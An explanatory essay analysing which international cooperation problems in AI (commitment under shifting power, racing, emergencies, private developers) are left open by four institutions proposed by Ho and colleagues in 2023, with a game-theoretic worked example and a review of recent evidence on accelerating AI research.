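# Cooperation problems in AI that proposed international institutions leave open

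## What are the four proposed AI institutions, and what is a cooperation problem?

International governance of AI is the attempt by states, together with companies and experts, to manage effects of AI that cross borders. By 2023, policymakers, technologists and researchers had begun to call for specific international bodies to do this. In July of that year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, drew these ideas together. It described four institutions for "advanced" AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems.

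Their case for acting internationally starts from the limits of national law. A model that one country permits can help someone elsewhere make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure, so a state with strict rules is still exposed to risks from lax rules abroad. Poorer societies may miss the benefits because they lack training, internet access or compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI). Inconsistent national rules may make developers unwilling to export. Governments that fear falling behind rivals may regulate less than they otherwise would.

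### The four institutions

Ho and colleagues started with functions and then grouped them into four institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI (the Commission), an Advanced AI Governance Organization (the Governance Organization), a Frontier AI Collaborative (the Collaborative) and an AI Safety Project (the Safety Project).

| Function | What it involves | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | Studying dangerous capabilities and unreliability, and ways to reduce them | Safety Project |
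| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | An international understanding of what AI may bring and how to limit the harm | Commission |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge models | Collaborative |
| Distribute and enable access | Supplying models, along with education, infrastructure and support for local business | Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines on how to develop, deploy and regulate AI | Governance Organization |
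| Support implementation of standards | Helping states and developers apply the guidelines | Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Governance Organization |
| Control inputs | Managing or monitoring models, compute, data and other ingredients | Governance Organization |

Control of inputs is the least developed of the eight. The paper's summary table assigns it to the Governance Organization, but the detailed description of that body covers only standards, implementation and monitoring.

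The Commission would be an intergovernmental body that convenes experts to assess the scientific understanding of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Ho and colleagues want broad geographic representation in its decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. They worry most that it would have little to assess. The IPCC report they cite for comparison had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. Governments might also push the findings towards their own interests, and AI has no mature discipline like climate science to help experts resist that pressure.

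The Governance Organization would handle regulation. It could be purely intergovernmental or include companies and civil society alongside states. Its models are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The extent of its monitoring is undecided. States might report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. The organization could go further and check whether countries have adopted the right rules, as ICAO does. The most intrusive option is to detect and inspect large data centres, modelled partly on the IAEA's nuclear safeguards.

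Setting standards by international committee is slow, and AI moves fast. Getting states to join is also difficult. Ho and colleagues suggest reserving access to AI technology or compute for participants, or restricting imports of AI from countries without a certificate, much as states refuse flights from places that ICAO has not certified. They would like the rules to apply to all countries, especially those whose firms lead the field. A club of like-minded states could decide faster, but might find it harder to enlist the rest later. Ho and colleagues are even more doubtful that states will join high-stakes agreements such as arms control treaties, since a state may fear that others will cheat in secret or that inspectors will expose its own secrets.

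The Collaborative would be a partnership of states and private firms that buys access to advanced AI, or builds its own, and shares it with societies that the market serves badly. One model is Gavi, which funds and bulk-buys vaccines for low-income countries. Another is the Atomic Development Authority, an international owner of nuclear technology that governments discussed after the Second World War but never created. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest that membership could reward states for accepting stricter regulation, and that a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own could make states less afraid of falling behind in a race. But a general-purpose AI model useful for development or defence is also useful for attack, so sharing the benefits may spread the danger. Ho and colleagues therefore consider excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. They also doubt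 that access alone would do much for countries short of infrastructure and skills.

The Safety Project would gather leading researchers and engineers in one place, with ample compute, to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would follow the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to widen later. Researchers would need access to the companies' models, and anyone with deep access could copy them. Some work, such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities, can be done through the interface that ordinary customers use, but studying a model's internal workings requires the model itself, though perhaps not the newest one. The project may also draw safety researchers away from frontier developers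 (the companies or state projects that build the most capable models of their time).

Ho and colleagues call their taxonomy of functions "not exhaustive" and do not argue that their grouping is the most promising one. Existing organisations could take on some of the roles, and some of the bodies could merge. Ho and colleagues consider the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair. Finding a missing function therefore does not refute their proposal. It is more useful to know whether the other functions depend on the missing one, and answering that requires understanding why states fail to cooperate.

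### Five kinds of cooperation problem

Keohane's *After Hegemony*, a standard work on international institutions, separates cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state helps the others just by pursuing its own interest, so they need no agreement. A cooperation problem exists where states would all gain from acting together but have a specific reason not to. Duncan Snidal, who wrote the AI proposal with ten others, had spent much of his career studying those reasons. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) distinguishes disputes over how to divide the gains, incentives to cheat, and several kinds of uncertainty. Two further problems matter for AI, the need for a common rule and promises that states lose their incentive to keep over time.

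The mildest cooperation problem is coordinating on a common rule. Motorists care less about which side of the road they drive on than about everyone using the same side. In AI, regulators in several countries might all gain if developers reported safety tests in a single format, whichever format that was. Once such a rule exists, nobody gains by breaking it, and Koremenos and colleagues use technical standards as their example of a case with no enforcement problem. States learned to solve this kind of problem early. Thompson and Snidal, in *International organization*, list unions for the telegraph (1865) and the post (1874) and a bureau of weights and measures (1875) among the first intergovernmental bodies.

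Often, though, the parties want a common arrangement but disagree about which one. Two friends who agree to share a flat must still decide who gets the larger bedroom. Every member of the Collaborative might gain from it, yet each would like its own companies to win the contracts and the other members to pay. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, uses a formal model to show that terms can be harder to agree on when they will last a long time. The longer they will last, the more each party can gain by holding out for better ones, even though the same long horizon makes the deal easier to enforce.

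A temptation to cheat arises when each party does best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. A flatmate who skips their turn on the cleaning rota still gets a clean kitchen if everyone else does theirs. Similarly, a government that has agreed to limit the size of AI training runs could gain a lead by secretly training a larger model.

The usual model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.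 Trusting the other to stay silent does not remove the temptation, because confessing would still mean going free instead of serving a token sentence.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI models choose in such situations, includes a version with autonomous weapons. A defence minister is negotiating limits with a rival state. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival holds back, and the worst is the reverse. Both states would prefer mutual limits to an arms race, but both have a reason to race.

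Cooperation is easier when the dilemma is repeated, because each side can retaliate later. In Fearon's example, one state doesn't shoot down another's spy satellites because the other could do the same in return. This threat works only if both sides care enough about the future and each can see what the other has done.

Parties often lack information about each other, which is a problem in its own right. The buyer of a used car does not know whether the seller is hiding a fault. A government that has agreed to limits on AI may not know whether a rival is breaking them, since, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, training runs can take place covertly. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what others are doing, about the consequences, and about what others want. With AI, a state may be unsure what its rival is training, how dangerous the result will be, and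 whether the rival wants safety or dominance. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that competition also gives states and firms a reason to conceal strategically relevant capabilities, which makes promises given in advance less credible.

Doubt about the other side can prevent cooperation even when nobody wants to cheat. The stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, models this problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter who trusts the other will stay. One who is unsure may settle for the hare, because hunting the stag alone brings nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both stable outcomes, and mistrust can keep the hunters in the second even though both prefer the first. Reassurance would solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's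 dilemma each side would still be tempted to cheat.

Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. Cobben and colleagues match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even a race to superintelligence (AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is closer to a stag hunt, because racing is so dangerous for every participant. When Cobben and colleagues had an AI model match 604 multi-party AI risks to six simple games, the average risk fitted three of them. That figure is probably high, because they had told the model to be inclusive, but the facts of a case still rarely settle which game applies. The game depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and governments seldom say how they rank them.

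In a commitment problem, a deal suits both sides today but fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. David Hume's example is two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither helps the other with the harvest because neither expects the favour to be returned, and both lose their crops. In AI, a state that expects to build superintelligence first might promise to share the benefits, but its rivals may have no way to hold it to that promise afterwards.

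More information about the present does little for Hume's farmers, who already understand each other well. In a stag hunt, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the problem disappears if the hunters act in turn, because once one has done a share of the work, the other wants to do the same. When the farmers act in turn, the one who has already received help has a strong reason to stay at home.

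### Why the problem determines the institution

Koremenos and colleagues argue that states design institutions to solve particular problems, which is why institutions differ in membership, powers and voting rules. In one of their cases, the World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to handle intellectual property, but the countries that generate most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization, which offered better enforcement.

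A standards body suits coordination problems. It needs experts, a forum and a way to publish the result, and states then comply because they wanted to anyway. It has nothing to offer a state that gains by cheating, since that state already knows the rule. A good chance of discovery and a loss that outweighs the gain would change that state's behaviour. Discovering cheating requires verification, the means by which one party establishes whether another is keeping an agreement. Someone must also be willing to impose the loss, and Koremenos and colleagues stress that sanctions hold only if the members who must apply them have an incentive to do so. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes a similar distinction. Conventions can be enough where interests coincide, but elsewhere cooperation may require repeated dealings, outside incentives or a way to make conditional promises binding.

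The word "standard" can obscure the difference between coordination and cooperation problems. Abbott and Snidal (2000) point out in *International "Standards" and International Governance* that standards play different roles in coordination and in prisoner's dilemmas, and that different governance arrangements typically go with each. The Governance Organization could issue both a common format for test reports and a rule that delays a profitable model until it passes a costly test. Both would be safety standards, but only the costly one would give a developer's home government a reason to ignore breaches.

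How many members an institution should have also depends on the problem. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, expects broad multilateral organisations to work for coordination problems but do poorly where states are tempted to defect. Koremenos and colleagues similarly conjecture that agreements that are harder to enforce will have fewer members. A scientific commission gains legitimacy from having many member countries, while a pact to limit AI development might have to begin with the few countries that could break it.

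Fearon thinks that sorting whole subjects into types of cooperation problem misdescribes what governments face, because almost every agreement begins with bargaining over terms and most then need enforcement. If governments negotiated a ceiling on training runs, the leading state would want it set just above its own largest model, and its rivals would want room to catch up. After they agreed on a number, each would still have to watch the others. Bargaining and enforcement are better understood as parts of a single negotiation. A body equipped to settle the number may have no way to find out who has exceeded it.

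## Which problems do the four institutions leave open?

An institution can fail to solve a cooperation problem in four ways. Its founding terms may give it no mandate to address the problem. It may have no instrument for changing what states or companies do, such as inspections, fines, subsidies or licences. The states or companies whose behaviour matters may not be members. Or it may act too slowly. A gap is a cooperation problem for which no single institution has the necessary mandate, instrument, members and speed.

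An institution with a mandate and wide membership can still fail. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, examines three past crises for lessons about AI, including COVID-19 and the WannaCry ransomware attack. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization (WHO) had a mandate and almost every country as a member, and it declared an emergency in January 2020. But it could not enforce anything, and each government chose its own response. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. According to the paper, the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction over it or a procedure ready.

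Four problems are likely to strain any institution for AI. A state may promise restraint and break the promise once it has pulled ahead. Leading states may race each other. An emergency may require governments to act together within days or hours. Finally, private companies build most frontier models, and treaties between states do not bind them directly.

### What Ho and colleagues wrote about rivalry

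The 2023 proposal covers competition between states. In their summary table, Ho and colleagues match the eight functions with four objectives, one of which is "Managing Geopolitical Risk Factors". For that objective, they enter "Yes" for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, and "Maybe" for developing frontier AI and distributing it. They enter "No" for safety research, consensus-building, setting standards and helping states apply them.

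The Governance Organization's "Yes" in that row describes how useful monitoring would be once rivals had an agreement. It doesn't explain how they would reach one. Ho and colleagues are more cautious in the text, where they write that the world "may eventually need international agreements" to address geopolitical risks. In a footnote, they expect adequate monitoring to be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides. They see some hope, since major powers may share an interest in safety and an agreement may be feasible where the rivalry is smaller.

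Inspectors can monitor compliance only with limits that a state has accepted. An enormous training run in a country that has accepted no limit is not a breach. Inspectors also need permission to enter. Ho and colleagues expect checks on states' own AI development to depend more on negotiated inspections than on "national technical means", the satellites and other tools with which a state watches its rivals from outside. Rivals would therefore have to agree on access as well as limits, and talks about access can fail even where a limit exists. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapons, but its members have never agreed on a way to verify the ban. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency to monitor national rules, backed up by a separate agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation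 Treaty (NPT).

Monitoring without an agreement could still reassure rivals in a stag hunt, but it would not remove the incentive to race in a prisoner's dilemma.

The "Yes" for controlling inputs is ambiguous too. The table's only existing example is semiconductor export controls, in which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands cooperate as allies to keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment from a competitor, China. Ho and colleagues expect input controls to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to make monitoring easier, but leading states could agree to keep chips from everybody else and still race each other.

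The "Maybe" for developing and distributing AI is based on two speculative uses of the Collaborative. It could serve as a reward for accepting regulation, and as a "technologically empowered neutral coalition" that makes a race less intense. Such a coalition would also reduce the competing powers' share of advanced AI.

The coalition would need AI close to the frontier to do this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly build it. The Collaborative could instead buy access from existing frontier developers, but most of them are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments, which a neutral coalition ought to balance, could cut off that access.

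To stop racing, rivals would need to agree to mutual restraint, with each limiting or slowing its own frontier AI development on condition that the others do the same. Ho and colleagues call high-stakes agreements of this kind "the more distant case". They note that large training runs use so much compute that outsiders may be able to track them, and that automated monitoring might protect secrets during inspections. Both points bear on whether a state could detect cheating, but Ho and colleagues leave aside why a leading state would accept limits at all. Later proposals for a single international developer, deterrence by sabotage or restrictive treaties start from that question.

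### Four institutions against four problems

"Not mentioned" means Ho and colleagues do not connect the institution with the problem. "Mentioned but presupposed" means they connect the two, but the institution could act only after someone else had solved the hard part. "Partly addressed" means the institution would do something about the problem itself.

| Problem | Commission | Governance Organization | Collaborative | Safety Project |
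|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment under shifting power | Not mentioned: it assesses evidence and binds nobody | Not mentioned: the stated worry is secret cheating, not open exit by a state that has pulled ahead | Partly addressed: a neutral coalition with strong AI would make falling behind less costly | Not mentioned: its research gives no hold over a future leader |
| Racing between leading states | Not mentioned: consensus-building gets a "No" for geopolitical risk | Mentioned but presupposed: it would monitor limits that rivals must first negotiate | Partly addressed: the coalition could soften a race, and access could reward restraint | Not mentioned: safety research gets a "No" for geopolitical risk |
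| Emergencies | Not mentioned: its product is scientific assessments | Mentioned but presupposed: small groups of states would handle urgent risks first | Partly addressed: its AI could detect failures and repair weak points, but it could not direct governments | Mentioned but presupposed: it would study accident response for others to carry out |
| Private developers | Not mentioned: it has no right to companies' data | Partly addressed: it could set standards and might audit or license, mostly through governments | Mentioned but presupposed: companies must agree to supply models | Mentioned but presupposed: companies must agree to open their models to researchers |

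No combination passes all four tests. The Collaborative does best, which is surprising because its main model is Gavi, a vaccine fund. But all three of its better grades come from a short passage that Ho and colleagues open with "More speculatively". If the Collaborative only bought AI for poor countries, as Gavi buys vaccines, it would lose those grades.

Commitment gets the least attention. Ho and colleagues worry that states will cheat in secret, but a state that has pulled ahead can also leave an agreement openly, and then the others would learn nothing new from a monitor. Losing the access to AI and compute that participants get would matter least to a state that has the best AI and plenty of its own chips.

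The "No" for consensus-building on racing may be too harsh. If the race is closer to a stag hunt, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, governments race partly because they are unsure how dangerous it is or whether their rivals see the danger. A Commission that both sides trusted could reduce that uncertainty. Ho and colleagues hope that scientific consensus will create "a shared desire" to reduce risks. A Commission would still have no way to restrain a government that understood the danger and expected to win anyway.

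Speed is the hardest requirement to meet in an emergency. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of leading or like-minded states may have to deal with urgent risks at first. They don't specify who would call these states together, what event would trigger a meeting or what the group could order. Other fields settle some of this in advance. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites the International Health Regulations, which set time limits for raising an alarm, and the IAEA's standard vocabulary for classifying incidents.

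Private developers receive more attention, but mainly as suppliers of models, and a company could refuse to supply them. The Governance Organization comes closer to controlling what companies do, but it would normally set standards for governments to enforce. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that a few firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments keep strong powers over these firms, but according to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models independently, and rely on what developers report or on voluntary access. An international body that worked through those regulators would have the same weakness.

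### How other proposals compare

These omissions could be specific to one paper. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, and the four institutions fall under five of them. The Commission comes under scientific consensus-building, the Safety Project under joint research, and the Collaborative under distribution of benefits. The Governance Organization comes under both coordination of policy and enforcement of standards or restrictions. None of the four appears under political consensus-building or under stabilization and emergency response.

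Enforcement is therefore present but weak. The Institute lists bans, moratoria, export controls, licences, registers of key materials and monitoring among the tools of this model. It places the Governance Organization there only because that body could monitor compliance. Other proposals in the same category include stronger powers. Altman and others propose an authority that could restrict deployment and set security levels. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose a watchdog with legal power to halt unlawful attempts at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in every area. States would still have to grant such powers. The Institute observes that the strength of an IAEA-type agency depends on supporting treaties and on specific incentives to take part.

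None of the four institutions covers emergency response, though most other authors had neglected it too. The Institute names only two AI proposals of this kind, a Global Foresight Observatory to improve preparedness and a Geotechnology Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. It also doubts whether an international body could react fast enough once a dangerous system was in use.

None of the four institutions would build political consensus, and this gap may matter just as much. Consensus-building forums help states find compromises and begin negotiating stricter regimes, and monitoring depends on this work. Many authors would leave it to existing bodies such as the G20 group of large economies. That may be sensible, since a new forum would not by itself make rivals more willing to agree. But the Governance Organization's most useful function would then depend on talks it did not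 control.

### Are the four institutions first steps?

Ho and colleagues do not claim to solve all these problems. They write of monitoring "a future governance regime" and call for further analysis. The best defence of their proposals is that easier cooperation prepares countries for harder cooperation. If scientists from rival countries agree on the dangers, their governments will have a better idea of what to limit. Inspectors can practise on modest rules before the risks grow. When a disaster makes governments willing to accept stricter rules, an organisation with trained staff will already exist to take on the work.

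History offers some support. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began as a fairly informal arrangement and gradually became the World Trade Organization. The IAEA opened in 1957 but took a leading role in non-proliferation only with the NPT of 1968. After the crash of 2008, governments replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states used the IAEA to negotiate safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that venues led by scientists can build trust between rivals, and that small meetings can gather support for solutions that larger ones later adopt.

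Most of these institutions grew, but the WHO still lacked the power to coordinate its members when COVID-19 arrived, over seventy years after it was founded. The financial crisis is also a poor test of what earlier institutions contribute. By Chatham House's own analysis, it hit all major economies alike, experts understood its cause, and a few officials had the authority to act. Any of these might explain the strong response. Chesterman gives most of the credit to crises themselves, and traces the IAEA back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

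Countries have already taken some first steps to cooperate on AI, but these did not lead steadily to harder forms of cooperation. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit launched AI safety institutes on several continents. Chesterman recounts that by 2025 the British and American institutes had new names, and that year's summit had replaced "AI safety" with "AI action".

A more general objection comes from research on treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually keep their agreements, even with little enforcement, but argue that this is a poor guide to future cooperation because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* describes the resulting dispute. An "enforcement school" holds that deep cooperation, which changes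 what states do, usually requires strong enforcement. A "managerial school" is more optimistic about what institutions can achieve without it. If the enforcement school is right, the Governance Organization could collect honest self-reports for ten years without learning whether a government would cancel a training run it badly wanted.

Institutions can also be slow to gain the powers they need. The IAEA's inspectors last received a major increase in powers in 1997, through the Additional Protocol, forty years after the agency opened. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that earlier regimes learned by doing, which is undesirable or even infeasible when the potential harm is severe and the time to respond is short.

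Supporting the reply would therefore take evidence other than membership numbers or compliance rates. Researchers could compare problems where states began with an easy institution against similar problems where they did not, counting institutions that stagnated as well as those that grew. They would need to find that states starting with easy cooperation later accepted more demanding obligations more often, and within years. For AI, the strongest evidence would be a leading state delaying or shrinking a training run because of an agreement that grew out of one of the milder institutions, while its rivals did the same.

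Research on environmental treaties suggests one way such growth might happen. Laurens and Hollway observe that states adapt some agreements many times and others never, and argue that adaptation becomes more likely when states learn something new about their partners' behaviour, preferences or circumstances. If that carries over to AI, visits to each other's data centres would make mutual restraint more likely than another set of shared guidelines would, even if there were at first no limits to check.

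## Why can states not simply promise restraint when AI shifts power?

Visits to data centres would show governments what their rivals are building now, but would not limit what a rival can demand in two years, when its AI may be far ahead. Hume's two farmers faced the same commitment problem. Both would have gained by helping with each other's harvest, but neither would help first because he didn't trust the other to return the favour.

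*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) builds a general account of war partly on this problem. Fighting is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it: they bluff about their strength and resolve, and no authority above them can hold either side to the settlement.

Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack later. In 1914, German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, which would endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because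 a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a bolder policy whatever its intentions. He thinks this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

Better information can even make conflict more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made repeated concessions, then went to war after it had become more certain of his aims. Similarly, a scientific commission or an inspector could tell a declining state how fast its rival's AI was improving, and so confirm its reasons to act early.

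### A worked example

A simplified version of Powell's model shows when a declining state would rather fight. State A is rising and state B is declining. They must divide benefits worth 1 today and F in total after that. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. A wins with probability p if they fight today and with a higher probability q if they fight later. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. A fight can be a war or any other use of power that settles the matter and involves such losses, which might include an attack on the rival's data centres.

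1. If B fights today, it wins with probability 1 − p, so it can expect (1 − p)(1 + F) − b.
2. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it today is everything, which is worth 1.
3. Later, A could fight and expect qF − a. It will not settle for less than that, whatever it has promised. The most that B can count on later is therefore the remainder, F − (qF − a), or (1 − q)F + a.
4. B prefers to fight today if (1 − p)(1 + F) − b is greater than 1 + (1 − q)F + a.

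The last inequality simplifies to:

F(q − p) > p + a + b

The left side is what B will lose in the future from A's rise. On the right, p is the most that A can offer as compensation today, because B could expect only 1 − p of today's benefits from fighting but could receive all of them under peace. The other two terms are the costs that both sides avoid by not fighting.

Suppose that F = 4, p = 0.5 and a = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything about real states.

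| A's later chance of winning (q) | B's cost of fighting (b) | B's payoff from fighting today | B's best payoff from peace | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 2.20 | Fights |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 2.40 | Keeps the peace |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 2.40 | Fights |

In the first case, a fight leaves each state with 2.3. If they split everything evenly for good, each would get 2.5. But A's half of the future would be worth only 2, and A could expect 2.8 by fighting later. B can work this out too, so it does not believe A would keep to the even split.

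The third case differs from the second only in that fighting has become cheap for B, as it might if B could sabotage A's data centres in secret. A rise in A's power that B would otherwise have tolerated is now enough to make it attack. (Sabotage would probably also be less decisive than war, which would make it less attractive than the table suggests.)

The example makes peace more likely by assuming that A will concede as much as it can accept. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes the demands and takes as much as its rival will tolerate. On that assumption, B's payoff from peace in the second case would be 2.0 instead of 2.4, so B would fight in that case too.

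### Why the speed of the shift matters

Powell found one condition behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. A large shift can therefore pass peacefully if it is slow enough.

In the example, suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in two equal steps, and the future is split into a middle period worth 1 and a remainder worth 3. The left side of the inequality is then 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 at the first step, against 0.9 on the right, and 3 × 0.125 = 0.375 at the second, against 1.025. B therefore never attacks, even though A ends up as strong as in the case where B did attack. When power shifts slowly, A can make its concessions to B in stages, and at each stage B is still strong enough to insist on the next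 one.

Powell also gives a version in which fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If that fraction is a fifth and the states care a lot about the future, they fight when A's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points.

A "period" here is the time between one settlement and the next, so the speed of diplomacy matters as well as the speed of the technology. A two-year shift would be gradual for governments that revised their terms every few months, but a single jump for governments that needed three years to negotiate a treaty.

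### Does AI shift power this fast?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It claims that commitment problems, more than bluffing, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. The risk depends on how quickly AI would change the odds in a conflict, which nobody has measured. The best recent evidence is about the pace of AI research inside companies.

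METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to EconoTimes, in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thought that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

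The headline number comes mostly from an index of benchmark scores, whose rise had sped up by a factor of 1.9. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much the conclusion depends on it.

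If AI is already speeding up AI research, the pace of progress may rise further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling of that pace. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and compute to test ideas. Under a simple assumption about how the two combine, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff produced estimates as high as twelvefold, though METR gave them limited weight.

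In response to METR's findings, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

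A second body of evidence comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models in November. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

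The curve does not show that OpenAI's AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The earlier part of the curve therefore understates how much the models were improving, which makes the recent part look more dramatic. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the acceleration is catch-up and will not last.

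One objection is that advances in AI have not yet given states more power. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with how AI performs on real work inside the companies that make it. The extrapolated length of task that AI can complete with 80% success is 33 times what OpenAI observes internally and 41 times what Google observes. These are software companies with strong reasons to adopt their own products. An army or a national economy has to buy equipment, retrain people and reorganise before it gets much from a better model. Fearon attributes the Japanese army's fighting ability in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to a decade of reforms, training and investment.

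I find this persuasive for most sources of state power, but less so for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs software and computers but not necessarily new ships or factories.

Power is relative, so if AI research speeds up equally everywhere, the odds in a conflict might hardly change. But a lead that stays the same in months becomes larger in capability. If one state's models remain six months ahead of another's and the pace of progress doubles, the gap between them grows to a year of progress at the old pace.

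B also acts on the q it expects. A government that believed superintelligence was a year away could conclude that it had to act now, even if armies would actually need ten years to use the technology. Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while Japan's own chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Governments can misjudge a rival that badly even when its strength consists of rifles and ships, and they know much less about unreleased AI models.

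The evidence therefore supports treating a fast shift in power as a real possibility, but it does not show that one is under way. Remedies for the commitment problem would be worth having in either case, if their drawbacks were small enough.

### Slowing the shift

The most direct remedy is for the rising state to rise more slowly. In the example, A can still grow stronger, because B keeps the peace as long as A's later chance of winning stays at or below 0.725. A also does better by holding back. If it limits itself to 0.70, it can secure at least 2.6, whereas aiming at 0.75 leads to a fight that leaves it with 2.3. Fearon argues more generally that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength, since this may avoid an attack.

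A state could break a promise to grow slowly, so the promise helps only if breaking it takes time and others would notice. A state that agreed to build no more large data centres would need months to reverse course, while one that kept a fully equipped data centre switched off could do so in an afternoon.

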